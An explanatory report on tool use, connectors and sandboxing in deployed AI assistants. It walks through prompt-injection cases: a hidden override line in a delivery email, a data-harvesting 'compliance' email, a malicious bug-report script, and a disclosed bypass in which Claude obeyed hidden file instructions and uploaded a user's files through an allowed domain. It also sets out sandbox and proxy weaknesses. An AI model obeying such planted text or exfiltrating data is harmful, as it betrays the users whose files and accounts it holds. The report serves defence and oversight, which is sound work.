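# Tool use, plugins and code execution in deployed frontier AI models: designs and safety practices

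## How a language model is given tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot open a web page, send a message or run code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell assistants that can do these things because ordinary software around the model picks out requests in its output and carries them out. A *tool* is a program that a model can call during a task, such as a search engine or a mail service. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines the term in nearly the same way. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness. An *agent* is a model whose scaffold lets it take several steps toward a goal without a new instruction for each.

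OpenAI opened ChatGPT to third-party plugins in March 2023 and a few months later gave programmers a standard way to describe tools to its models. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the same purpose. By the end of 2025 both companies were selling agents that worked in a web browser or on the command line of the user's computer.

A language model that only writes text can do harm by giving a bad answer. If the model has tools, the same error can delete a folder or email a private document to a stranger. People outside the companies that develop these models have to judge that risk largely from what the companies publish, which is hard to understand without some knowledge of how models use tools.

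### The loop

The scaffold first puts a list of tools into the model's *context*, the text that the model receives before it writes anything. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. One example in OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, is a weather tool that takes a location. OpenAI's software inserts these entries into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax that the model was trained on. The model never receives the tool's code, so it has to rely on the written entry.

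The model then writes either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) says that during training, OpenAI shows the model examples of tools in use and their effects, and the model learns from these when and how to write a call. It adds that the model "only proposes a tool call". Anthropic's *How tool use works* likewise says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

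The scaffold sits between the model's proposal and the action, and scaffolds vary widely in what they check. The sample program in OpenAI's guide, which fetches a horoscope, checks that the call names the right function and then runs it, which is enough for such a low-risk task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes several settings for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the scaffold stops and asks a person before it edits a file or runs a command. This stopping point is called an *approval gate*. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automatic check, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

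Once the scaffold has run the call, it adds the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces this process message by message for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model writes a call to the command-line tool to print the file. Codex runs the command, appends both the call and the file's contents to the context under a shared identifier, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a call. Bolin notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of calls before that happens.

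The context has a fixed maximum length. When a long task exceeds it, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so it advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. Presumably, instructions not to do something can be lost too.

It also matters whose computer runs the loop, because an approval gate has to be in the same place. When a company builds its own product on Anthropic's models and defines its own tools, its program receives each call and can refuse it. For web search and hosted code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several searches may have finished before the customer's program receives anything. The customer usually gets a record of the calls, but only after they have run.

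Writers differ slightly on what the word "harness" covers. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, includes the tools, sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), memory, permission boundaries and the loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and treats the tools and the environment as separate parts. Under either definition, a safety test of the model alone leaves much of the product untested. Anthropic says that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

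### Four families of tools

Tools differ most, for safety purposes, in who runs them and whose credentials they use: the passwords, keys and signed-in sessions that open accounts.

A **hosted code interpreter** runs model-written code on the developer's servers. In its simplest form, it needs none of the user's credentials. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container, an isolated part of a server, with one processor, five gibibytes of memory and no internet access, where code can reach only the files in its workspace. OpenAI likewise describes its Python interpreter as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. OpenAI's newer hosted environment, which runs other languages as well as Python, can use the network to call outside services that require a key. According to Xu and colleagues, the model and the container hold only a placeholder for the key, and a proxy at the edge of the system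 swaps in the real one when the request is going to an approved destination.

**Browsers and computer control** let a model use websites and programs made for people. The calls are clicks, keystrokes and page loads, and the results are page text or screenshots. The credentials depend on where the browser runs. Claude Code can drive the user's own Chrome browser, and Anthropic states that it shares the browser's login state, so it can reach any site where the user is signed in. It hands control to the user at a login page. OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, has a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes this mode as starting without the user's existing cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in.

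The other arrangement is a remote browser on the developer's servers. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's cloud browser worked only on public pages and would stop at any login. The August version, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, describes a form through which the user signs in. The password goes to the remote browser without passing through the model, and the session stays signed in for later tasks. Keeping the password from the model does not limit what the model can do in the account once the user has signed in.

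**Connectors** link an assistant to a third-party service such as mail, a calendar or a shop. The service, or a small server in front of it, carries out the action. Usually the user signs in once and grants the assistant a token, a revocable key used in place of the password, which lets the assistant act in the user's name. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users set each action to always run, require approval or stay blocked, so Claude can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. The developer's other protections may not cover connectors. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools that arrive through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

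When a model is given a **command line on the user's own machine**, the scaffold also runs on that machine and executes commands as the user. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that it can use any command they could run themselves. Without further limits, that includes commands that use any keys and passwords saved on the disk. OpenAI's *Codex CLI*, the command-line version of Codex, likewise reads, changes and runs code on the user's machine in a directory the user selects. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent by default, typically to the current project folder, and network access starts switched off.

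### One request, one hostile email

For example, an assistant might have access to its user's mail and calendar, with a scaffold that lists five tools: search mail, read a message, send a message, list events, and create an event. The user might then ask for a summary of today's mail.

At this point the context holds the developer's instructions, the tool list and the user's sentence. The model writes a call to the search tool with today's date. The scaffold checks that the tool may run without confirmation, queries the mail service with the user's token and appends the results to the context. The search returns three messages: a colleague's note moving a meeting to three o'clock, a supplier's invoice, and a courier's notice of an apparently missed delivery. The courier's notice also contains a line, not displayed by the user's mail program, instructing any AI assistant to ignore its previous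 instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

(The instruction is borrowed from Anthropic's own illustration. The hidden line in a delivery notice comes from UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides in which the concealed text orders the assistant to delete files.)

Nobody has made a mistake so far, since the request was reasonable, the call was permitted, and the mail service returned what was in the mailbox. The model must now write its next message. This could be the summary, perhaps with a warning about the odd delivery notice, or a call to the send tool that would email ten private messages to a stranger.

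An attacker can get a model to write a tool call through *prompt injection*, which is text placed in content the model reads, meant to make it do something its user did not ask for. This works because everything in the context reaches the model in one stream. Software splits it all into tokens, the word fragments on which a language model operates, and the user's request and the attacker's text are, in UT Austin's words, "the same kind of tokens". Databases have a similar weakness, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers largely fixed that by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input channel for data.

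Each message in the context carries a role, such as user or tool, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks these roles by authority. Tool output has no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions inside it unless someone with authority has said otherwise. A model follows this ranking only as far as its training has taught it to, and OpenAI acknowledges in the specification that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The exception also creates a risk, but removing it would make the product much less useful, because people do ask assistants to deal with whatever a colleague's email requests. In its help page for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI advises users against open-ended requests to check their mail and handle everything, since a broad request makes it easier for an attacker's text to pass as part of the task.

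Real attacks are subtler than a line beginning with "ignore". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but among ordinary chores it mentions that the assistant has full authorisation to fetch an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI adds that filters for malicious text do not usually catch such messages, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. Fortune (December 2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

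This explains the interest in limiting the damage, which OpenAI describes using two terms from older security work. A *source* is a way for an outsider to influence the model, and a *sink* is an action that becomes dangerous once the model is influenced. An attack needs both. In the mail example, the source is the inbox, since anyone who has the address can send a message to it. The send tool is the obvious sink, but the calendar is one too, since an invitation to an outside address can include the text of a private message in its description.

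The developer cannot block untrusted content from an email assistant without also blocking the inbox. The same point appears in UT Austin's slides, which use a framing from the programmer Simon Willison in which data theft requires private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, and removing any one of them stops it. A mailbox supplies both the private data and the untrusted content, so the developer can only restrict the channel. If sending needs approval, a user who wanted a summary will see a request to forward ten messages to a stranger and will probably refuse, although Anthropic concedes that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts. If sending is always allowed, the messages go out and cannot be recalled. Even an assistant that cannot send data or take other risky actions could still obey a hidden instruction to leave the invoice out of the summary.

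### What a developer can publish

Four kinds of document might help an outsider judge whether this mail assistant is safe. Companies' titles for these documents do not always match their contents.

*Safety principles for tools* state how the products should behave and what limits they should have. One is OpenAI's rule that tool output carries no authority. Anthropic has five principles for agents, including human control and secure interactions. Outsiders can use such principles to identify a breach of a company's own policy, such as an agent forwarding a user's mailbox without permission, but not to tell how often such breaches happen.

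A *description of safeguards* sets out what the company has built. For example, OpenAI describes Safe Url, a mechanism that detects when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party and either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a safeguard exists by using the product or, for Codex CLI, by reading the source code, which OpenAI publishes. The automated monitoring described in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* runs on the company's servers, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it.

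*Test results* measure how well the safeguards work. Companies often publish them in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model or product. How useful a result is depends on the details published with it. For the restructuring email, OpenAI gives a success rate and the user's exact request, but not the number of trials or the model. The figure is evidence that the attack was serious, but it doesn't measure ChatGPT's resistance in general. Anthropic says that each company tests its agents by its own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. An outsider can follow one company's score over time, if the test stays the same, but cannot use such scores to rank companies.

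A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. (Anthropic also calls its five agent principles a "framework", but they are separate.) Outsiders can use a safety framework to check whether a company took the precautions it promised for a model with dangerous abilities. The framework may include little detail about particular tools, and a company can have a long and careful one but never have published whether its assistant asks before sending email.

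## Product documentation: which developers ship which tools

What developers tell their customers is usually the best evidence that a tool exists, which people need to know before they can judge its safeguards. Developers publish help pages for people who use an assistant such as ChatGPT, and technical guides for programmers who reach a model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Companies write both to get people using the product, so the details that matter for safety are mixed in with set-up instructions and sample code.

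### The inventory in December 2026

In the table below, "available" means that the developer offers the tool to ordinary customers. "Limited" means that the tool is in preview or beta, or is restricted to certain plans or regions. "Not found" means that the developer's overview of its tools does not list it. "Not checked" means that we did not check whether the developer offers the tool.

| Developer | Hosted code execution | Web search | Browser or computer control | Third-party connectors | Command-line agent | Date of the evidence |
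|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Available | Available | Available in the API; limited in ChatGPT | Available | Available (Codex CLI) | API guides undated, with GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra; ChatGPT, July–August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Available | Available | Available | Available in Claude's apps; limited in the API (beta) | Available (Claude Code) | Tool versions of March–August 2026; API connector, November 2025 |
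| Google | Available | Available | Limited (preview) | Available | Available (Gemini CLI) | Undated, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini CLI, 2025 |
| xAI | Available | Available | Not found | Available | Available (Grok Build) | October 2026; connectors, June 2026 |
| Mistral | Available | Available | Not checked | Available | Available (Vibe CLI) | Undated, with Mistral Large 4; Vibe, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Available (OpenAI models on Azure) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Undated, with GPT-5.5 |
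| Meta, Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance, Z.ai | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |

OpenAI's guide to its tools is undated, though its sample code calls GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Tool reference* is more helpful because most tool names include a date. The newest web search tool is dated March 18, 2026, and the newest browser and computer tools are dated August 1. A programmer has to open a tool's own page to find out whether a particular model, such as Claude Fable 5, supports it.

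Google's row has the weakest evidence of the first five. *Using Tools with Gemini API* lists the tools without naming a model, and the sample on *Eksekusi kode*, the Indonesian edition of Google's page on code execution, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Gemini 4 may have more tools than the row suggests, or different limits on them. The entry for connectors comes from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its documentation describes a setting that links Gemini to remote MCP servers. MIT's *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of thirty agents, includes Gemini CLI.

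xAI's *Tools Overview*, last updated on October 10, 2026, offers Grok 4.7 with web search, a search of posts on X and a Python interpreter. It has no entry for controlling a browser or a computer, although Grok's web search can open pages to read them. Tech Dev Notes (2026), an outside site, lists the pages of xAI's documentation as of June 28, and these include two on connectors for Grok. Real Python, a site for programmers, describes Grok Build as a command-line coding product that runs on Grok 4.7.

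Mistral's documentation index has pages on a code interpreter, web search, connectors and sandboxes. Its *Vibe gets to work* (2026) presents Vibe as one agent for office work and coding that can handle an inbox, a calendar and a code project.

Microsoft's single entry is a command-line tool that it documents for another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft and four of the five Chinese developers also have their own agents. MIT lists Microsoft's Copilot Agents, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop, Moonshot's Kimi OK Computer and Z.ai's AutoGLM. It classes the Alibaba and ByteDance products as browser agents. The list shows that these products existed in 2025, but not which tools they have now.

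OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (Indonesian for "release notes"). ChatGPT Work is an agent that works across a customer's connected apps and files, and it can run on a schedule or when an event triggers it. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, its earlier product for such tasks, and has also retired the Atlas browser. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* gave August 9 as the browser's last day, and OpenAI's help index now has an entry on its retirement. Atlas's logged-out mode, a safeguard that OpenAI described, is therefore no longer available.

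### Whose machine runs the tool

Anthropic marks each tool in its reference as "server" or "client". Anthropic's servers run web search, page fetching, code execution and the link to MCP servers. The customer's software runs the command line, the text editor, the memory store and the two tools for operating a browser or a whole desktop. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* states of the browser tool that "nothing runs on Anthropic's side".

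Google divides tools between its own servers and the customer's in nearly the same way. It runs search and Python code on its own servers within a single request and returns a finished answer. For computer control, Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* instructs customers to write the program that carries out each proposed click or keystroke. OpenAI's guide to its shell tool, which lets a model run commands, describes one mode in which OpenAI manages the container and another in which the customer hosts everything. According to *OpenAI Server Tools*, part of the documentation for the web framework Symfony, OpenAI's computer control runs on the customer's side.

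In all three companies' APIs, the customer runs the tools that have the most access to accounts and machines. The customer can therefore require approval before every click, but the developer's documentation can only recommend safeguards for these tools, whereas for a hosted tool it can describe the safeguards in place. For example, Anthropic states that its code container has no internet access, and this applies to every customer who uses the container. OpenAI tells customers to sandbox every shell command, keep lists of allowed or forbidden commands, and log what the tool does, but an outsider cannot tell how many of them do.

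Some products fall on both sides of this division. A customer can run the same Mistral Managed Agent inside its own program, on its own servers, or on Mistral's. One of the local options, meant for development, runs commands directly on the host machine without a container. An outsider who knows only that a company uses a Mistral agent therefore knows little about how well the agent is confined.

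ChatGPT now has both a cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, and a local browser on the user's Mac or Windows computer. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the local browser has its own saved state, password management and extensions. The local browser can also use tools provided by the web page it has open, so whoever runs the website adds to the model's list of tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT discovers these tools automatically and that the user doesn't need to install or configure anything.

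### What is on from the start

A model accessed through an API has no tools until the programmer lists them in the request, and after that it decides when to call one. The important defaults are in each tool's settings, and a single company can choose opposite defaults for different tools.

OpenAI's Agents API, a beta service, runs the whole agent loop for the customer. Its hosted sandboxes allow outbound network access by default, according to OpenAI's guide to them. Customers can block this access or restrict it to a list of up to 100 named hosts, and the guide's sample program blocks it. Codex blocks outbound access by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, so knowing that an OpenAI agent is "sandboxed" isn't enough to tell whether it has network access by default. The difference may be justified, since a hosted sandbox holds only what the customer puts in it, while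 a coding agent on a laptop runs among the user's files.

Approval gates also differ between companies. By default, OpenAI's API asks for approval before it shares any data with an outside MCP server. The programmer can waive this for particular tools or the whole server. OpenAI recommends approvals for sensitive data, although its sample code for reading a user's Google Calendar turns them off.

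xAI has made its API compatible with OpenAI's, so that programmers can switch with few changes. But xAI's *Remote MCP Tools* lists OpenAI's approval setting as unsupported, and xAI manages the connection to the server itself. A programmer who moves an agent from OpenAI to xAI would lose the gate and have to replace it, for instance by running the tool as a custom function in their own software.

Mistral leaves customers to build their own approval steps. Its connectors announcement describes "human-in-the-loop approval flows" that a customer can implement before a tool runs. Its documentation also includes a recipe for a bank support agent that can read customer accounts and search the web. The recipe implements Willison's rule from the mail example by turning off web search once the agent has read private data, but it protects only the customers who use it.

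For people who use finished products, the developer or an employer makes these choices. According to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, the built-in browser in Cowork, its agent for office work, is on by default for Team plans as the feature rolls out. Anthropic also turns on cookie import by default for Team and Enterprise plans, which lets users bring signed-in sessions over from another browser. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, an owner has to turn cookie import on. ChatGPT Work has a stricter default for websites. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the default setting is "Always ask", which means the agent asks before it uses a site. There are two looser settings, and OpenAI discourages using the loosest.

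Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a model write a short program that calls several tools, instead of writing one call at a time. OpenAI calls this Programmatic Tool Calling and enables it by default in the Agents API. In Anthropic's API, the model calls tools directly by default, and code can call a tool only if the programmer has listed code as a permitted caller for that tool.

### Who controls the model, the scaffold and the tool

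OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold in Codex. OpenAI explains in *Codex now generally available* that it trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the scaffold behind Codex CLI, and tuned the scaffold's instructions, tool definitions and loop to suit the model. Claude Code, Grok Build and Vibe also come from companies that develop models. A company that controls both parts can test the combination that customers will use, and is clearly responsible for fixing any faults.

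Codex is also partly open source. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex CLI, its software development kit, and the base environment for the cloud version, but not for the code editor extension or the web version. Outsiders can therefore check exactly when Codex CLI pauses to ask for approval and how those rules change over time. For Codex on the web, they have to rely on OpenAI's description. Even for Codex CLI, the published code is limited evidence of how the tool behaves, because the model is closed and anyone can change the scaffold before running it.

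For most agents outside the large developers, one company sells the model and another builds the scaffold. According to MIT, almost all the agents in its index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A safety test that OpenAI ran with its own scaffold does not cover a customer's scaffold, which may lack the approval gate or include a tool that OpenAI has never seen.

A deployment can involve more than two companies. When a business uses GPT-5.5 through Azure, OpenAI has trained the model, Microsoft provides the service, and the business decides which commands to allow. In the local mode that Microsoft documents, the business also runs those commands on its own machines. If an agent in this mode deletes the wrong folder, the relevant safeguards might be OpenAI's, Microsoft's or the business's own.

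A tool's name may not show which company runs it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to many models, offers a tool called Web Fetch. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Use Server-Side Tools*, requests go to Anthropic's own service when the customer uses an Anthropic model, and to Exa.ai, a separate company, for all other models. A customer who switches between an Anthropic model and another developer's model therefore also changes which company fetches web pages, and any filtering that company applies.

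OpenAI has also been handing over control of tools. Its API has included its own connectors for services such as Gmail, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams, and the functions it lists for them only search and read. OpenAI has deprecated these connectors for models released after September 1, 2026, though older models keep them. With newer models, the customer connects to an MCP server instead. OpenAI warns that it has not verified remote MCP servers and that they can let a model send data and take actions as well as read. For the mail assistant in the earlier example, the change would put another party, the MCP server's operator, between the model and the inbox. A business can avoid this by running its own private MCP server and connecting it through a tunnel that OpenAI provides.

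### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the model runs on its developer's or a business partner's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that define the model. Anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Mistral describes its own Mistral Large 4 as open-weight, along with two Chinese models that it resells, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

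The weights do not include tools. A model may have learned in training how to write a tool call, and Mistral describes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as optimised for coding and agentic work. But whoever deploys the model has to write the list of tools and run the calls. They also decide whether to build a sandbox, when, if ever, to ask a person, and whether to watch for misuse.

Even a complete table row for DeepSeek would therefore cover only the products that DeepSeek itself runs. If a business builds an agent on the same model through Mistral, Mistral and the business are responsible for the safeguards, while a hobbyist who runs the model at home with full command-line access is solely responsible for them. Similarly, one customer can use Mistral Large 4 with the approvals and network rules in Mistral's agent software, and someone else can download it and use it without restrictions.

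Resellers supply some of the missing tools. OpenRouter, a company that gives programmers access to models from many developers, has begun to offer its own containers for running a model's commands. DigitalOcean provides its computer-control tool only for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer who wants another model to operate a desktop has to find the software elsewhere or write it.

The developer of an open-weight model still has some influence, because any resistance to prompt injection the model acquired in training comes with the weights. Outsiders can test that resistance directly and more freely than they can test a closed model's, and they can repeat the test later on exactly the same weights. But further training can weaken the resistance, and the developer cannot recall the model, monitor its use or send a fix to people who have already downloaded it. The deployer's documents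 would be the useful ones for oversight, but the deployer may be a small firm that has published nothing.

### Changes, rollouts and regions

Product documentation describes current products, and companies don't always mark what they changed when they revise it. Two versions of xAI's tools overview are available, one from May 26, 2026 and one from October. In the later version, the company added image generation to the list, replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.7 in the sample code and began to call itself SpaceXSI. The October page gives the date of the last update but doesn't list the changes. These edits are harmless, but a company could remove a safeguard from the list in the same way.

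The model behind a product can change too. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that several retired names for Grok models "now silently redirect" to Grok 4.3 or to a coding model. A business whose program uses one of the old names would get a different model without changing its code, and its earlier safety tests would no longer apply. xAI does offer names tied to a fixed version. Anthropic addresses the same problem for tools with dated versions, releasing a new one when a tool's behaviour changes and keeping the older ones available.

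Product descriptions can quickly go out of date. Notebookcheck, a technology site, dates the new sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser to August 25, 2026. A July risk assessment that assumed the browser could never enter a private account would have been correct for only a few weeks. Pages can also contradict themselves, as OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent does when it first states that the product is no longer available and a few lines later lists the plans on which it is "currently available".

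Release notes are better evidence, because they are dated and record removals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, for instance, report on October 16, 2026 that the company has retired the connectors that administrators used to synchronise whole document stores, and direct customers to apps that look files up in real time. But a dated announcement does not establish who has a feature. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones in stages, with Pro, Enterprise and university customers getting it before others, and it says that availability of the cloud browser "may vary during rollout". Where the cloud browser is available, ChatGPT determines when it runs, rather than the user.

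Availability also varies by region. OpenAI restricts the cloud browser to "supported regions", so a tester in one country may be unable to reproduce what a tester in another has found. OpenRouter's containers work only through its global address, and requests sent through its European or American regional addresses return an error. A customer that uses regional routing to keep its data in Europe therefore has to run the model's commands outside OpenRouter's sandbox.

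## Engineering documents: how code execution is confined

Customers may learn from a help page that code runs in a sandbox, but outsiders have to read engineering posts and security guides to find out what the sandbox blocks. Companies differ in how much they explain in these documents. Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's article *How we contain Claude across products* in a post of the same name, complains that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's article as an exception.

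### The 2023 code interpreter

OpenAI announced a code interpreter for ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the model's code ran in a Python session behind a firewall, with temporary disk space. Users could upload a file, ask for an analysis and download the result. The session lasted for the whole chat, up to a time limit, so the model could build on code it had run earlier. OpenAI limited each session's computing resources and blocked its internet access. The company acknowledged that the block made the interpreter less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

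Under this design, malicious code can do little damage. If a hidden instruction in an uploaded spreadsheet gets the model to write such code, the code can corrupt the files in that session or return a false total, but it can't send the spreadsheet to anyone because it has no outside connection.

### Packages, repositories and secrets

A coding agent could do little in that environment. It needs a copy of the customer's repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history), and most projects won't run until someone has downloaded the outside code packages they use. Some of those downloads require a key.

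The cloud version of Codex splits each task into two phases. In the setup phase, the customer's scripts install packages with full internet access and any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, switches off internet access before the model starts work. A hijacked model therefore cannot steal those secrets or send code out. The setup phase is still exposed, since a malicious package could run while both the secrets and the internet are available.

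Customers can turn internet access back on for the model. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The bug report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug. When Codex runs it, the script sends details of the latest change to the code to an attacker's server.

To reduce this risk, customers can limit Codex to a list of domains and to the types of web request that normally only read data. OpenAI's ready-made list for common downloads has 71 domains, including github.com, where an attacker can also have an account. When OpenAI introduced these settings in 2025, Willison called its approach sensible because access is off until the customer turns it on.

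GitHub chose a looser default for its Copilot cloud agent. A firewall limits the agent's internet access but allows a recommended list of domains so that the agent can download packages. If the firewall blocks a connection while the agent is preparing a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub adds a warning to the pull request so that the reviewer can see that the agent tried to connect to a domain outside the list.

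### Containers and virtual machines

Containers and virtual machines both give code its own file system. A container normally shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

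Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company uses both. On claude.ai, the model's code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container with gVisor, software that handles most of the code's requests to the operating system so they do not reach the host's kernel directly. Files last for one session. None of this code runs on the user's machine, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers apart from one another.

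Claude Cowork runs on the user's desktop and works with their files. Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it put the first version of Cowork inside a full virtual machine. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selects, and little else on the computer. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete anything. A hijacked agent could still ruin the files in a writable folder, but it couldn't reach the rest of the disk.

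Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. It moved the agent loop because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved the MCP servers that run on the user's computer, some of which need access to other local programs. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install. The model's code still runs inside the virtual machine, but the virtual machine does not contain an unsafe local server.

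Isolation also makes it harder for the customer's security team to detect threats. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but this software can't detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Operating-system sandboxes

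Codex and Claude Code can also confine commands on the user's machine without a virtual machine. The operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them. Both products use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent suited to a coding agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how OpenAI built one. OpenAI rejected AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps, because it works only when an app's needs are known in advance. It also rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the user's real files and tools and because Windows Home doesn't include it.

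OpenAI's first prototype tried to block network access by putting a dead address in the settings that programs consult when they connect. Ordinary tools then failed to connect, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, and Wiesen calls the protection only "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that account. A command can write to a file only if both the account and a special identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission. The user needs administrator rights to set this up. A customer told only that network access was "off" could not have known whether they had the prototype or the version with a firewall.

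By default, both companies' sandboxes let commands read most of the computer but write only to the project folder and a few temporary or user-approved locations. Some files inside the project folder are also read-only. Codex protects the project's Git data and Codex's own configuration. Claude Code protects its settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that the default still lets commands read files containing passwords and keys.

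Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. File tools, web tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox and follow other rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude can still open that file with its Read tool unless a separate rule prevents that.

This kind of gap is common. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 gave the model several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, had shell, file, browser, web and MCP routes. Of the 152 projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation control and 70% some form of sandboxing. The study recorded whether a control was present but did not test whether it worked.

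### Lists of allowed domains

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a program on the same computer that passes traffic on. The proxy checks the requested domain against the user's list of allowed domains, which starts empty. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain, and the command waits for the answer.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check which domain a command named but not what the command sends. Anthropic warns that code may be able to name an allowed domain but reach a different one, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give code a way to send out stolen data. OpenAI offers a similar proxy for local use of Codex, but it is off by default. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands have unrestricted outbound access.

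Cowork also had a list of allowed domains, but an outside researcher disclosed a way around it. The list included Anthropic's servers because Cowork has to contact them. The attacker put a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers unless they carry the token issued to the virtual machine sending them.

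Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything a program can do there. That is a good reason to be careful with long lists of allowed domains, including ready-made ones.

### Keeping keys away from the code

Developers can also prevent the model's code from reading credentials. Codex's cloud version deletes them before the model starts, and Cowork leaves them in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real key, as OpenAI's hosted environment does.

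Placeholders take some work to set up. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name each one. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to insert the key. Placeholders protect only against theft. Code that cannot read a GitHub key can still use it through the proxy to delete a repository, if the key allows that.

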